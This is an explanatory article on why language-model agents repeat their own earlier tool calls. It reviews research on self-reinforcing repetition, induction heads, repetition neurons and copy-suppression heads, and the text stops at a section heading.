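# Why language-model agents repeat their own earlier actions as their context fills with them

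## How an agent's transcript grows and what counts as a harmful repeat

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing software, researching a question or playing a video game. The model only produces text, so another program, the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results as more text. Agents often repeat an earlier command and get the same result, sometimes many times in a row. Engineers call this looping, or say the agent is stuck.

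The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while the agent works. The model can therefore use information about its own past only if that information is in its context, which is all the text it reads before writing its next output. The transcript is the part of the context that records the agent's past actions and their results. The main explanations of looping are that the transcript contains something harmful, has grown too long, or has lost information.

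### How a model continues a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software picks "all", it adds that word to the context and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. From the second token on, the model is continuing a text that it partly wrote.

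The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A tool call may be twenty tokens long, and the product is then often tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probability of "all the", measured in nats, is ln 0.44 + ln 0.77 = −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a rise of 3 nats by about 20.

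The software still has to pick a token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) gives greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, as the simplest method. Greedy decoding turns the same context into the same output every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution.

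Attention connects the next token to the rest of the context. At each position, the network computes a weight for every earlier position and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. So a command from four hundred steps ago can still affect the agent's next command.

### The agent loop

A language model adds each token it writes to its context before predicting the next, and an agent does the same with whole actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a context from general instructions, tool descriptions, a note on which files the agent may touch, the current working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model makes a tool call,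 the harness runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the context, and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the cycle in one line. Let $C_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action that the model writes, and $o_t$ the observation, which is whatever the environment returns. Then

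$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where ⊕ stands for appending. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the action worked. A failed call goes into the transcript word for word with its error message right behind it, and there it stays.

Leaving old calls in the transcript saves money. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the old prompt, unchanged, which Bolin says is deliberate. The provider can reuse its earlier computation only where the beginning of the new prompt matches exactly. With that reuse, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. When a setting changes partway through, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the old message alone. Rewriting an old call would lose the saved computation for everything after it. An agent of this design therefore keeps its complete record until it nearly fills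 the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing the old items with a shorter list that represents them.

### When a repeat is a loop

Repeating a command is no fault in itself. An agent that is waiting for a long computation has to ask about its status more than once, and an agent that edits code ought to rerun the tests afterward. The trouble starts when the agent already has the answer. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, turn this into a definition that a program can check. They give each step a signature,

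$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

where κ normalizes the call, so that differences in whitespace or in the order of the arguments do not count. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The call and the observation have to match the same earlier step, and the observation has to match it to the byte. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that do.

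Their example comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, working in CodeGym, a collection of coding problems presented as tasks for tool-using agents. The agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited online server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and gets back the coordinates 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, it runs the same search twice in a row and gets 3,0 both times. It had never marked the server as visited, so the search could not return anything else. It marks the server only later in the run, after which a new search would make sense.

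Loops like this are common even when the agent has its full history in context. On CodeGym, Chen and colleagues found at least one loop in 29.0% of runs by Qwen3-8B, 26.0% of runs by the larger Qwen3-32B and 44.0% of runs by Llama-3.1-8B. Among Google's Gemini models, the rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. For most of these models, the rate rises once the harness summarizes the history.

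It is harder to establish how much harm the loops do. In runs with summarized history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the time when it looped and 12% when it did not; for Qwen3-8B the figures were 85% and 68%. But these gaps may partly reflect task difficulty, since a hard task gives an agent more chances to repeat itself and is more likely to fail anyway. The same research gives a reason to take this concern seriously. In full-history runs of Qwen3-8B, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high with an exact loop as without one, and twice as high with a repeated call that *did* return something new. The harm that is certain is more modest. Each looping action uses tokens and a step, out of a budget of 30 rounds in CodeGym, and returns nothing new.

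The exact-match rule also flags harmless repeats and misses real loops. If an agent polls a job twice while the job is still running, the two identical replies count as a loop, though polling again was sensible. If it reruns a failing test after an edit and gets the same error, that also counts, although the agent has learned that the edit did not help. A timestamp in the output is enough to hide a real loop. Harnesses built for daily use have different rules. The *Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent after four identical pairs of action and observation, or after three if the results are errors. It also flags two pairs that alternate for six cycles. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* lets developers relax the rule for a tool that they know repeats harmlessly.

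The strict rule is still the better choice for research, because looser rules mostly catch ordinary exploration. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the arguments changed only slightly or the call returned the same observation. They found near-duplicates in 75.7% of full-history tasks, and more often in tasks Qwen3-8B solved than in tasks it failed.

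### The Pokémon observation

The problem became widely known through Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to play *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming them in March 2025, when the model was Google's most capable. The agent first finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept modifying the harness, and a second run with a fixed harness took about half as long. According to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent tended to favor actions from its history over new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Drew Breunig's essay *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) spread the observation among developers under the name "context distraction" and explained it as the model focusing too much on its context and neglecting what it learned in training.

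That may be right, but the Pokémon runs can't establish it, and Google itself calls the phenomenon anecdotal. The report doesn't compare the agent's behavior in the same game position with a shorter context, or with an equally long one that held no past actions. The context was also changing in other ways. The harness replaced the action history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, so detail was lost even as text piled up. False beliefs also got into the summaries and the list of goals. At several points the agent spent many hours looking for TEA, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. Google calls this "context poisoning" and considers it closely related to the looping. But an agent that keeps looking for TEA may just be pursuing a goal that is still on its list, rather than copying an old action.

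Google's account includes some evidence that context length alone does not explain the main agent's trouble. A separately prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro planned routes for the main agent, often over contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and found paths of up to 50 moves. A context of that size evidently did not stop the model from planning. However, the main agent's trouble began well above 100,000 tokens, and the route-planning evidence is also anecdotal.

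### Three explanations of the same repeat

The repeats in the Pokémon runs have three possible causes, which are hard to separate. One is copying. Language models tend to reproduce strings already in their context, and a transcript is full of the agent's own commands. A repeat is copied if the earlier action's presence in the context makes the agent more likely to take that action again.

Another possible cause of repetition is the length of the context itself. A model may use its context less well as the context grows, whatever the text is about. An old result would then have less influence on the next step, and the agent would repeat an obvious move.

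A repeat is re-derived when the agent chooses an action again because the task and the state of the environment still seem to call for it, as they did the first time. This can happen because nothing in the environment has changed, or because the record of the first attempt is gone. It can happen in a short context, and without the old text making the action more likely. Gumaan describes an extreme case in which the harness deletes a failed call. The model then receives the same text as before the attempt, and under greedy decoding it will write the same call again.

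The search for unvisited servers could be a repeat by copying or by re-derivation. The third search came right after the second, and the harness in that experiment keeps the six most recent messages word for word even when it summarizes the rest. The second call and its result were therefore still in the model's context, so the model could have copied the call. But the server was also still unmarked, so re-derivation explains the third search about as well.

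Copying and length are also hard to separate because they tend to rise together. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' reasoning on math problems repeated text from the prompt, counting overlapping runs of three units (3-grams). As prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the overlap rose in every model, from 41.5% to 70.8% in Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% in Claude, the least affected. The models were copying the question, not their own past actions, but the result makes it plausible that a long transcript encourages copying. If it does, length and copying are not entirely competing explanations.

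An invented example shows how the three causes can lead to the same result. A user asks an agent to make a website log people out after 60 minutes instead of 30.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("session_timeout")` | no matches |
| 2 | `list("config/")` | `app.yaml`, `db.yaml` |
| 3 | `read("config/app.yaml")` | a long file with a heading "session" but no timeout |
| 4 | `search("session_timeout")` | no matches |

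Step 4 is a loop by the definition above. If copying is the cause, the call in step 1 made the same call more likely in step 4, because once the model had written `search(`, it could copy the rest. If length is the cause, the file in step 3 was 80,000 tokens long, and after that much text the "no matches" result from step 1 lost its influence on the model. If the model re-derived the search, it still had a timeout to find and had just read the word "session" in the heading, so searching for `session_timeout` was as reasonable as it had been in step 1. The search would seem even more reasonable if the harness had since shortened step 1 to "looked through the project".

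Editing the context just before step 4 and measuring how probable the repeated search then is might show which cause was at work. Reading the logs will not, because each cause produces the same log. Replacing step 1 with a note that a search for the obvious setting name found nothing should weaken a copied repeat, because the note removes the search string but keeps the information. Cutting the long file down to three relevant lines should weaken a repeat caused by context length. Deleting step 1 removes the source of a copied repeat but makes a re-derived one more likely, since the context no longer shows that the search failed.

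Suppose the model gave the search a probability of 0.2 at step 1, which serves as the baseline. A probability of 0.02 at step 4 would mean that the record of the failure had made the search less likely, and that the agent repeated it by chance. A probability of 0.2 would suggest that the record made no difference and the model chose the search again independently of it. A probability of 0.54, a rise of 1 nat in log probability, would mean that something in the transcript was making the failed call more likely. The heading in step 3 could have this effect as well as the earlier call, so a clean test has to compare contexts that differ only in the earlier call.

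## How repetition strengthens itself in generated text

Well before agents were in wide use, researchers used plain sentences to compare contexts that differ only in an earlier string. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model of 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, it continued a passage about a lunar crater with one plausible sentence, then a sentence giving the crater's location, which it repeated word for word until the text ended. In the Wikipedia articles, a sentence repeats the one before it only 0.02% of the time, so the model can't have learned to loop by imitating loops of that kind.

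### Repeating a sentence on purpose

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues wrote the repeats themselves. They took a sentence, added up to 100 copies after it, and recorded the probability the model gave each token. With "I love oranges", for example, they could measure how the probability of "oranges" after "I love" changes once the context already contains the sentence one, two or fifty times.

Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token in copy $n$, given all the text before it. Copy 0 is the original, and the sentence has $L$ tokens. The three measures are

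$$TP_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{n,l}$$

$$IP_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}\,\right]$$

$$WR_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p_{n,l} > p_{0,l} \text{ and token } l \text{ is the model's top choice}\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So $TP$ is the average token probability, $IP$ is the share of tokens that have become more probable than they were in the original, and $WR$, the winner rate, is the share that greedy decoding would now pick as well. Xu and colleagues averaged each measure over 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

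In all three collections, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, all three measures rose almost monotonically and then leveled off. This effect, called self-reinforcement, occurs even with random strings, so the repeated sentence does not have to be meaningful or written by the model. It also occurs in text that the model generates itself. In the crater loop, the probability of "located" rose from one round to the next.

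When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also reached higher values of $TP$ and $WR$. They leave the deeper reasons for future work, but part of it may be arithmetic. Suppose that an earlier copy multiplies the odds of a token by 20. A token that started at 0.3 then reaches 0.9 and is certain to be the top choice, which would close a loop, while one that started at 0.001 reaches only 0.02 and is probably still less likely than some other token.

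Nearly every position in a sentence comes after the repeat has begun, so a high average $TP$ mostly means that the model will finish a repeat once it has started one. The average obscures how likely the model is to start a repeat at the first token, which matters at least as much for an agent choosing its next command.

### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

Greedy decoding adds to this effect in two ways. It always picks the most probable token, so it tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability, which are the ones that repetition strengthens most. Once every token of a sentence is the most probable choice, greedy decoding must produce the sentence again, and the added copy tends to raise the probabilities further.

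With sampling, the model can stop repeating a sentence at any token, but this becomes less likely as copies accumulate and each token's probability rises. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the model repeats the whole sentence only 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it repeats the sentence 82% of the time. Greedy decoding repeats it every time in both cases.

In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) looked for the effect in ordinary text generated by GPT2-XL, without planted copies. They measured the share of all n-grams (runs of n tokens) in the text that recurred with a higher average probability than before. For runs of four tokens, the share was 37.8% under greedy decoding, 4.8% when sampling from the five most probable tokens, and 1.7% when sampling from the smallest set of tokens covering 95% of the probability. The gap is partly due to greedy text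 repeating itself more, since only n-grams that recur can count.

### One shared token is enough

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) also began with exact repetition, an extreme case, in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies produced a large rise in all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even strings of random tokens approached a probability of 1, whereas such strings had gained less in Xu's earlier model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the newer models differ because they are larger and were trained on far more data. If so, a low starting probability limits this effect less in larger models.

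Yan and colleagues then kept a few chosen tokens in place in each copy of a sentence and replaced the rest with new random ones, which gives sequences like "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". A single token that stayed the same became more probable with each copy. When two tokens stayed, the appearance of one raised the probability of the other, and this effect grew as the pair occurred together more often. They call this token co-occurrence reinforcement. For two adjacent tokens, several repeats raised the probability from about 0 to 0.4. For tokens with others between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. Keeping more tokens strengthened the effect, and so did using a larger model, especially for tokens that were not adjacent.

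The same tendency is useful in few-shot learning, where the user puts a few solved examples in the context and the model answers a new question in the same manner. Yan and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B on multiple-choice exam questions and found that it learned the form of an answer from the text repeated across the examples rather than from their content. The model was just as likely to reply with one of the letters A to D after they replaced the examples' questions and answer options with random tokens, but much less likely after they replaced the option labels and the word "Answer:" with equivalents such as "Reply".

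Repetition can also teach the model the wrong thing. In another test, the researchers moved the correct option to D in all five examples, so every example was still accurate. Accuracy on new questions whose answer was D rose to 77.2%, compared with 59.5% with balanced examples, but accuracy on all other questions fell from 64.4% to 58.1%.

### Training data or the network

Researchers have traced the tendency both to repetition in the training text and to the workings of the trained network.

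The main evidence that training data contributes to repetition comes from Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how many word pairs recur within a passage, split each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Because other differences between the parts could explain this correlation, Li and colleagues also trained a model on the full Wikipedia collection while hiding repeated n-grams from the attention mechanism 60% of the time. This reduced the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47.1% to 9.8%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38.3%.

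Yan and colleagues offer a reason why a model would learn to repeat. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model that ignored this pattern would predict the text worse. The pattern is also consistent with the 0.02% figure, because names and topic words often recur in human writing even though whole sentences rarely do. The model extends the pattern from words to sentences. Li's intervention fits this explanation, since the model that had learned less from repeats was clearly worse at predicting real text.

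However, Li and colleagues left the words of the corpus as they were and changed which of them the network could attend to during training. Their result shows that a model has to use repeats during training before it loops this badly, but not that the corpus alone determines how badly it loops.

Researchers have identified parts of the network that carry out the repetition. The best known are induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes "repetition neurons", which often amplify the signal from those heads. When Yan and colleagues blocked each token's attention to the token just before it, reinforcement became about ten times weaker.

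Repetition seems to strengthen itself through more than one mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of getting Pythia models into the same loops. In one, the model started from an ordinary sentence and fell into the loop by itself. In the other, the prompt already contained the looping text twice, and the model continued it. The probability of the repeated text rose in both cases, but it started high in the first and low in the second. Many attention heads each contributed a little to the spontaneous loops, while a few heads produced the copied loops and some others counteracted them. If a developer disabled one circuit, the loops could therefore continue through another.

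None of this contradicts the training-data explanation, since models learn their circuits from training data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on artificial text, which controlled how often word pairs recurred and how reliably the second word followed the first. Whether induction heads formed depended on the repetition in that text.

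A small experiment separates the two influences better than any result from full-size models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) trained a Transformer of about 85 million parameters to search a graph with five branches. The training examples chose a branch at random on each visit to the center, so they showed no preference for returning to the same one. Under greedy decoding, the trained model still went down its favorite branch almost 12 times per search on average. From one visit to the next, its top choice stayed the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never acts on a second choice, so the context held no record of it to copy. Much of this looping therefore happens because the model comes back to a similar decision and makes the same small error again.

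The self-reinforcement, however, came from the training data. In a related version of the task, the probability of continuing a loop stayed roughly constant for as long as the loop lasted. When Pipis and colleagues kept the same architecture but made one training example in a thousand an endless loop, that probability climbed toward 1 as the model repeated the loop. This suggests that a network can return to the same choice even if nothing in its training data encourages it to, but that it learns self-reinforcement from repetition in the data, and very little repetition is enough. Graph search is very different from natural language, so these results show what is possible more than what typically happens in language models.

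### What a census of existing models can settle

If training text decided everything, models trained on the same text ought to repeat themselves alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked this across 17 existing models. The procedure gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, and then shows it only the latest two tokens again:

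$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Some of these runs end at a fixed point, a token that the model then repeats forever. The fixed-point fraction is the share of 96 random starts that end this way.

Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are nearly the same size and were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, but the fraction was 0.43 for Pythia and 0.05 for GPT-Neo. Larger models in each family showed the same pattern. Both families are Transformers, so the general architecture doesn't explain the difference. About half the runs of the larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline token, much as in Pythia, but those models then moved on to something else while Pythia stayed there.

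So corpus and size together do not determine the outcome, on this measure at least. It is still unclear what does, because the families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and other choices. As Vera Zúñiga points out, a comparison of finished models also cannot overturn Li's experiment, because Li and colleagues changed the training and observed the effect. Even the most promising comparison in the census, between Pythia trained on the Pile and Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, is hard to interpret. Their fixed-point fractions are almost the same at 410 million parameters, 0.46 and 0.43 respectively. But the deduplicated corpus is smaller, and training went through it almost one and a half times, which put much of the repetition back.

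The measure also has little in common with what agents do. Vera Zúñiga's companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), reports that fixed points vanished in four of six models when the context grew from two tokens to 16. Adding nine tokens of chat formatting at the front lowered one model's fraction from 0.95 to 0. Nobody has yet linked the fraction to the amount of repetition in normal output, so it can't predict which models will loop when given a 50,000-token transcript.

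### What newer models confirm

Most measurements from 2022 and 2023 come from models that nobody would choose for an agent today, and even then there were signs that repetition was declining. Li and colleagues found that it fell steeply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but only a little beyond that size. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on instructions and answers with few repeats cut the share of repeated word pairs from 47.8% to 15.1%.

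Severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models competition math problems and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a small Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, in only 4%. The probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop and became increasingly concentrated as the text repeated, as in Xu's experiment. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops.

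Later studies support this finding. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of pruned language models, reports that when a sentence about a cemetery was repeated, the token probabilities quickly leveled off near their maximum. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) extends the finding to models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often two such models said it over the next 20 seconds. Recent models can still fall into loops without any planted copies. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 samples on a long Chinese task, though ten samples give only a rough rate and don't show whether the probabilities were building up. The effect is well confirmed in open models, but these studies don't establish its size in the leading closed models.

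### Results between the repeats

Unlike these texts, an agent's transcript has a result between one copy of a command and the next. Wang (2026) found in *When More Becomes Less* that this kind of separation can change the effect of repetition. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the block, the probability rose with the number of copies and leveled off. In a new sentence after the block, it rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in the new sentence was 0.22 after three copies and 0.07 after thirty. All 13 models that Wang tested showed a drop of this kind, so more copies do not always make another repetition more likely once other text comes in between.

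A transcript also differs from Wang's block because its copies are spread out. Each copy follows the same markup that opens a tool call, which is closer to the recurring frames in Yan's experiments, where reinforcement built up even though the words in between kept changing. But Yan's sequences were five to ten tokens long, and a tool result can run to thousands. A reasonable guess is that self-reinforcement acts most strongly inside a call, as with the copied ending of the `session_timeout` search, while the decision to search at all depends more on everything else in the context.

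The result of a call can also discourage repetition. "No matches" or "permission denied" is a good reason not to issue the same call again, whereas another copy of "I love oranges" gives the model no reason to stop writing it. A failed call in the context should therefore make the model more likely to repeat that call, while the result should make it less likely to. Experiments on plain sentences cannot show which effect is larger.

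## The attention circuits that copy earlier text

Researchers have traced the copying of earlier text in very small language models to pairs of attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Each layer has many heads, and later layers can use the information they collect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a "previous-token head" in one layer and an "induction head" in a later layer together continue a string that has appeared before.

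### Copying a tool call token by token

Suppose an agent's transcript contains the call `search(query="x")`, split into the tokens `search`, `(`, `query`, `="`, `x` and `")`. At each position, the previous-token head records which token came just before, so the position of `(` is marked "after `search`" and that of `x` is marked "after `="`".

Some steps later, the agent writes `search` again. The induction head compares this token with the marks at all earlier positions and finds a match at the old `(`, which followed `search` the first time. It attends to that position and raises the probability that the next token is `(`. If the model writes `(`, the next match is at the old `query`, and so on.

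| Second call so far | Mark that matches | Token that gains probability |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | after `search` | `(` |
| `search(` | after `(` | `query` |
| `search(query` | after `query` | `="` |
| `search(query="` | after `="` | `x` |
| `search(query="x` | after `x` | `")` |

In simplified form, the weight that the induction head gives an earlier position $j$ from the current position $t$ is

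$$A_{t,j} \propto \exp\big(q(x_t)\cdot k(x_{j-1})\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current token, $x_{j-1}$ is the token just before position $j$, and $q$ and $k$ turn tokens into vectors whose product is large when the tokens are the same. The head then raises the logit of $x_j$, which is the token's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. If `x` had a probability of 0.1 without the head, it would now have 0.45.

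The weight depends on the token before position $j$, and a head cannot get that information from position $j$ unless an earlier layer has put it there, so ordinary one-layer models do not develop induction heads. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could combine information from each position and the one before it. One-layer models then became much better at using their context, as deeper models do when induction heads form. The circuit also explains why reinforcement weakened when Yan and colleagues blocked attention to the previous token, which stopped earlier layers from copying information about that token into the next position.

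The result of the first search, "No matches", comes after the old call's last token, so it doesn't affect any of these matches. The circuit promotes `x` just as strongly as if the search had succeeded. The failure can affect the model's output only through other parts of the network.

### Why a shared opening is enough

One matching token is enough to trigger copying, so it can begin partway through a string. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely.

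An agent's calls share much longer openings. Suppose the agent has searched for `x` and should now search for `y`. The correct call starts with the same four tokens as the old one, and after `="` the induction head promotes `x`. The model will write `y` only if the rest of the network outweighs this effect. The model may also partly copy its choice of tool, since every call follows the same markup and `search` came after that markup last time.

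Olsson and colleagues observed a small drawback of this kind in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They compared a model before and after the short period of training in which its induction heads formed. The later model was better at predicting names and phrases that recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

If the agent has already searched for several things, a match on `="` alone points to all of them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about "the", which precedes many different nouns in one text, so a model needs more context to predict the next noun. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replicated the circuit in two-layer models and found that the heads also matched pairs of tokens, which gives them more context.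 For a tool call, a longer match helps only if it extends back beyond the shared opening, to whatever the agent read or wrote before the call. If the agent has just received the same error message as last time, the match would then point to the call that followed that error.

Attention heads that copy earlier text can also match text that is only similar. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied random strings but also matched lines of the same kind, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and only weakly to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" contains the same word. If heads like this are active in agents, an agent could become more likely to repeat an earlier call when its situation resembles the one in which it made that call.

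### Finding the heads and switching them off

Researchers find induction heads in a larger model by giving it text that is predictable only because it repeats. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, drew 50 random tokens and repeated the sequence four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives, from each token, to the tokens that came right after that same token in earlier copies. They averaged the score over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest scores reached 0.98.

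Crosbie and Shutova then ablated the top heads by replacing each one's output with its average over other text, so that it carried no information about the current context. The model had to label sequences after seeing ten labeled examples. In one task, "X H X H" was labeled "Foo" because it repeats two letters, and a random sequence was labeled "Bar". Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

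| Task | Full model | Top 3% of heads ablated | Only their matching blocked | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters repeated (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| One letter repeated (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Fruit paired with animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

For the third column of figures, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the letter tasks, this hurt performance almost as much as ablating the heads, which is good evidence that the matching itself matters, rather than another function of the heads. On ordinary language tasks, ablation removed most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

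A developer can't simply remove these heads to stop an agent from looping, because the agent also needs them to pick up the format of a tool's output or a convention in the user's code. Recognizing a repeated pattern is a different task from writing one, so these tests don't show how much the heads contribute to loops.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

After attention, each layer passes every position through a second network of units called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for the neurons involved in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. A few neurons became much more active, and their activity kept rising as the loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second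 cluster in the model's middle layers.

Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in normal text caused loops. In one example, Hiraoka and Inui activated the neurons while Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks. The model finished its sentence and then began to repeat text from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to make the model return to earlier text. But activating random neurons also caused many loops, which suggests that some of the effect comes from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are activated.

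In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ablated repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together, in Llama-3.1-8B. They used labeling tasks much like Crosbie and Shutova's, with ten examples each, and measured recall, the share of sequences with a pattern that the model labeled correctly. Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered recall by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Ablating both lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks.

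These figures somewhat overstate the damage. Without its induction heads, the model labeled more of the random sequences correctly, so part of the change was a shift toward answering "no pattern". On the repeated-letters task, recall fell by 77 points for sequences with a pattern and rose by 15 for random ones, an average loss of 31 points.

Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the neurons, which enforce repeated output. Their joint ablation doesn't clearly establish this. If the heads acted only through the neurons, completely ablating either would have the same effect as ablating both. Ablating both had a larger effect, which could mean that each ablation was only partial, or that the heads and neurons also affect the output by separate routes. Hiraoka and Inui's comparison is also consistent with separate routes, since the neurons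 and induction heads peaked in similar layers in Gemma but did not line up closely in Pythia or Llama.

Doan and colleagues also tested 100 texts that had looped. Ablating the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%, and ablating the top 3% of induction heads reduced it sharply. Removing more heads brought some of it back, and removing random heads also reduced repetition slightly. Ablating neurons in the middle layers reduced loops while lowering recall by only 2 to 7 points. In translation tests, it lowered quality by less than one point on the standard BLEU scale, compared with 4 to 12 points for the late neurons. At least in this model, some of the components that contribute to loops can be disabled without losing much of the ability to learn from context.

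### Heads that hold copying back

Other heads make copying less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one such head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the context. The suppression head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

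The same head also lowered the probability of the next token in repeated random sequences, more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small, so it works directly against induction. A model therefore contains both attention heads that make it more likely to repeat `x` after `search(query="` and heads that make it less likely. The suppression occurs when the model confidently predicts a token that has appeared before, whether or not the earlier search returned anything.

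Suppression can also make a copying head look less important in an ablation than it is. When a researcher removes the copying head, the suppression head has less to suppress, so the copied token regains some of its probability. In a task where GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right name, later heads partly made up for the loss of the three heads that copied the name. Weaker suppression accounted for 39% of that compensation.

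### The "induction head toxicity" account

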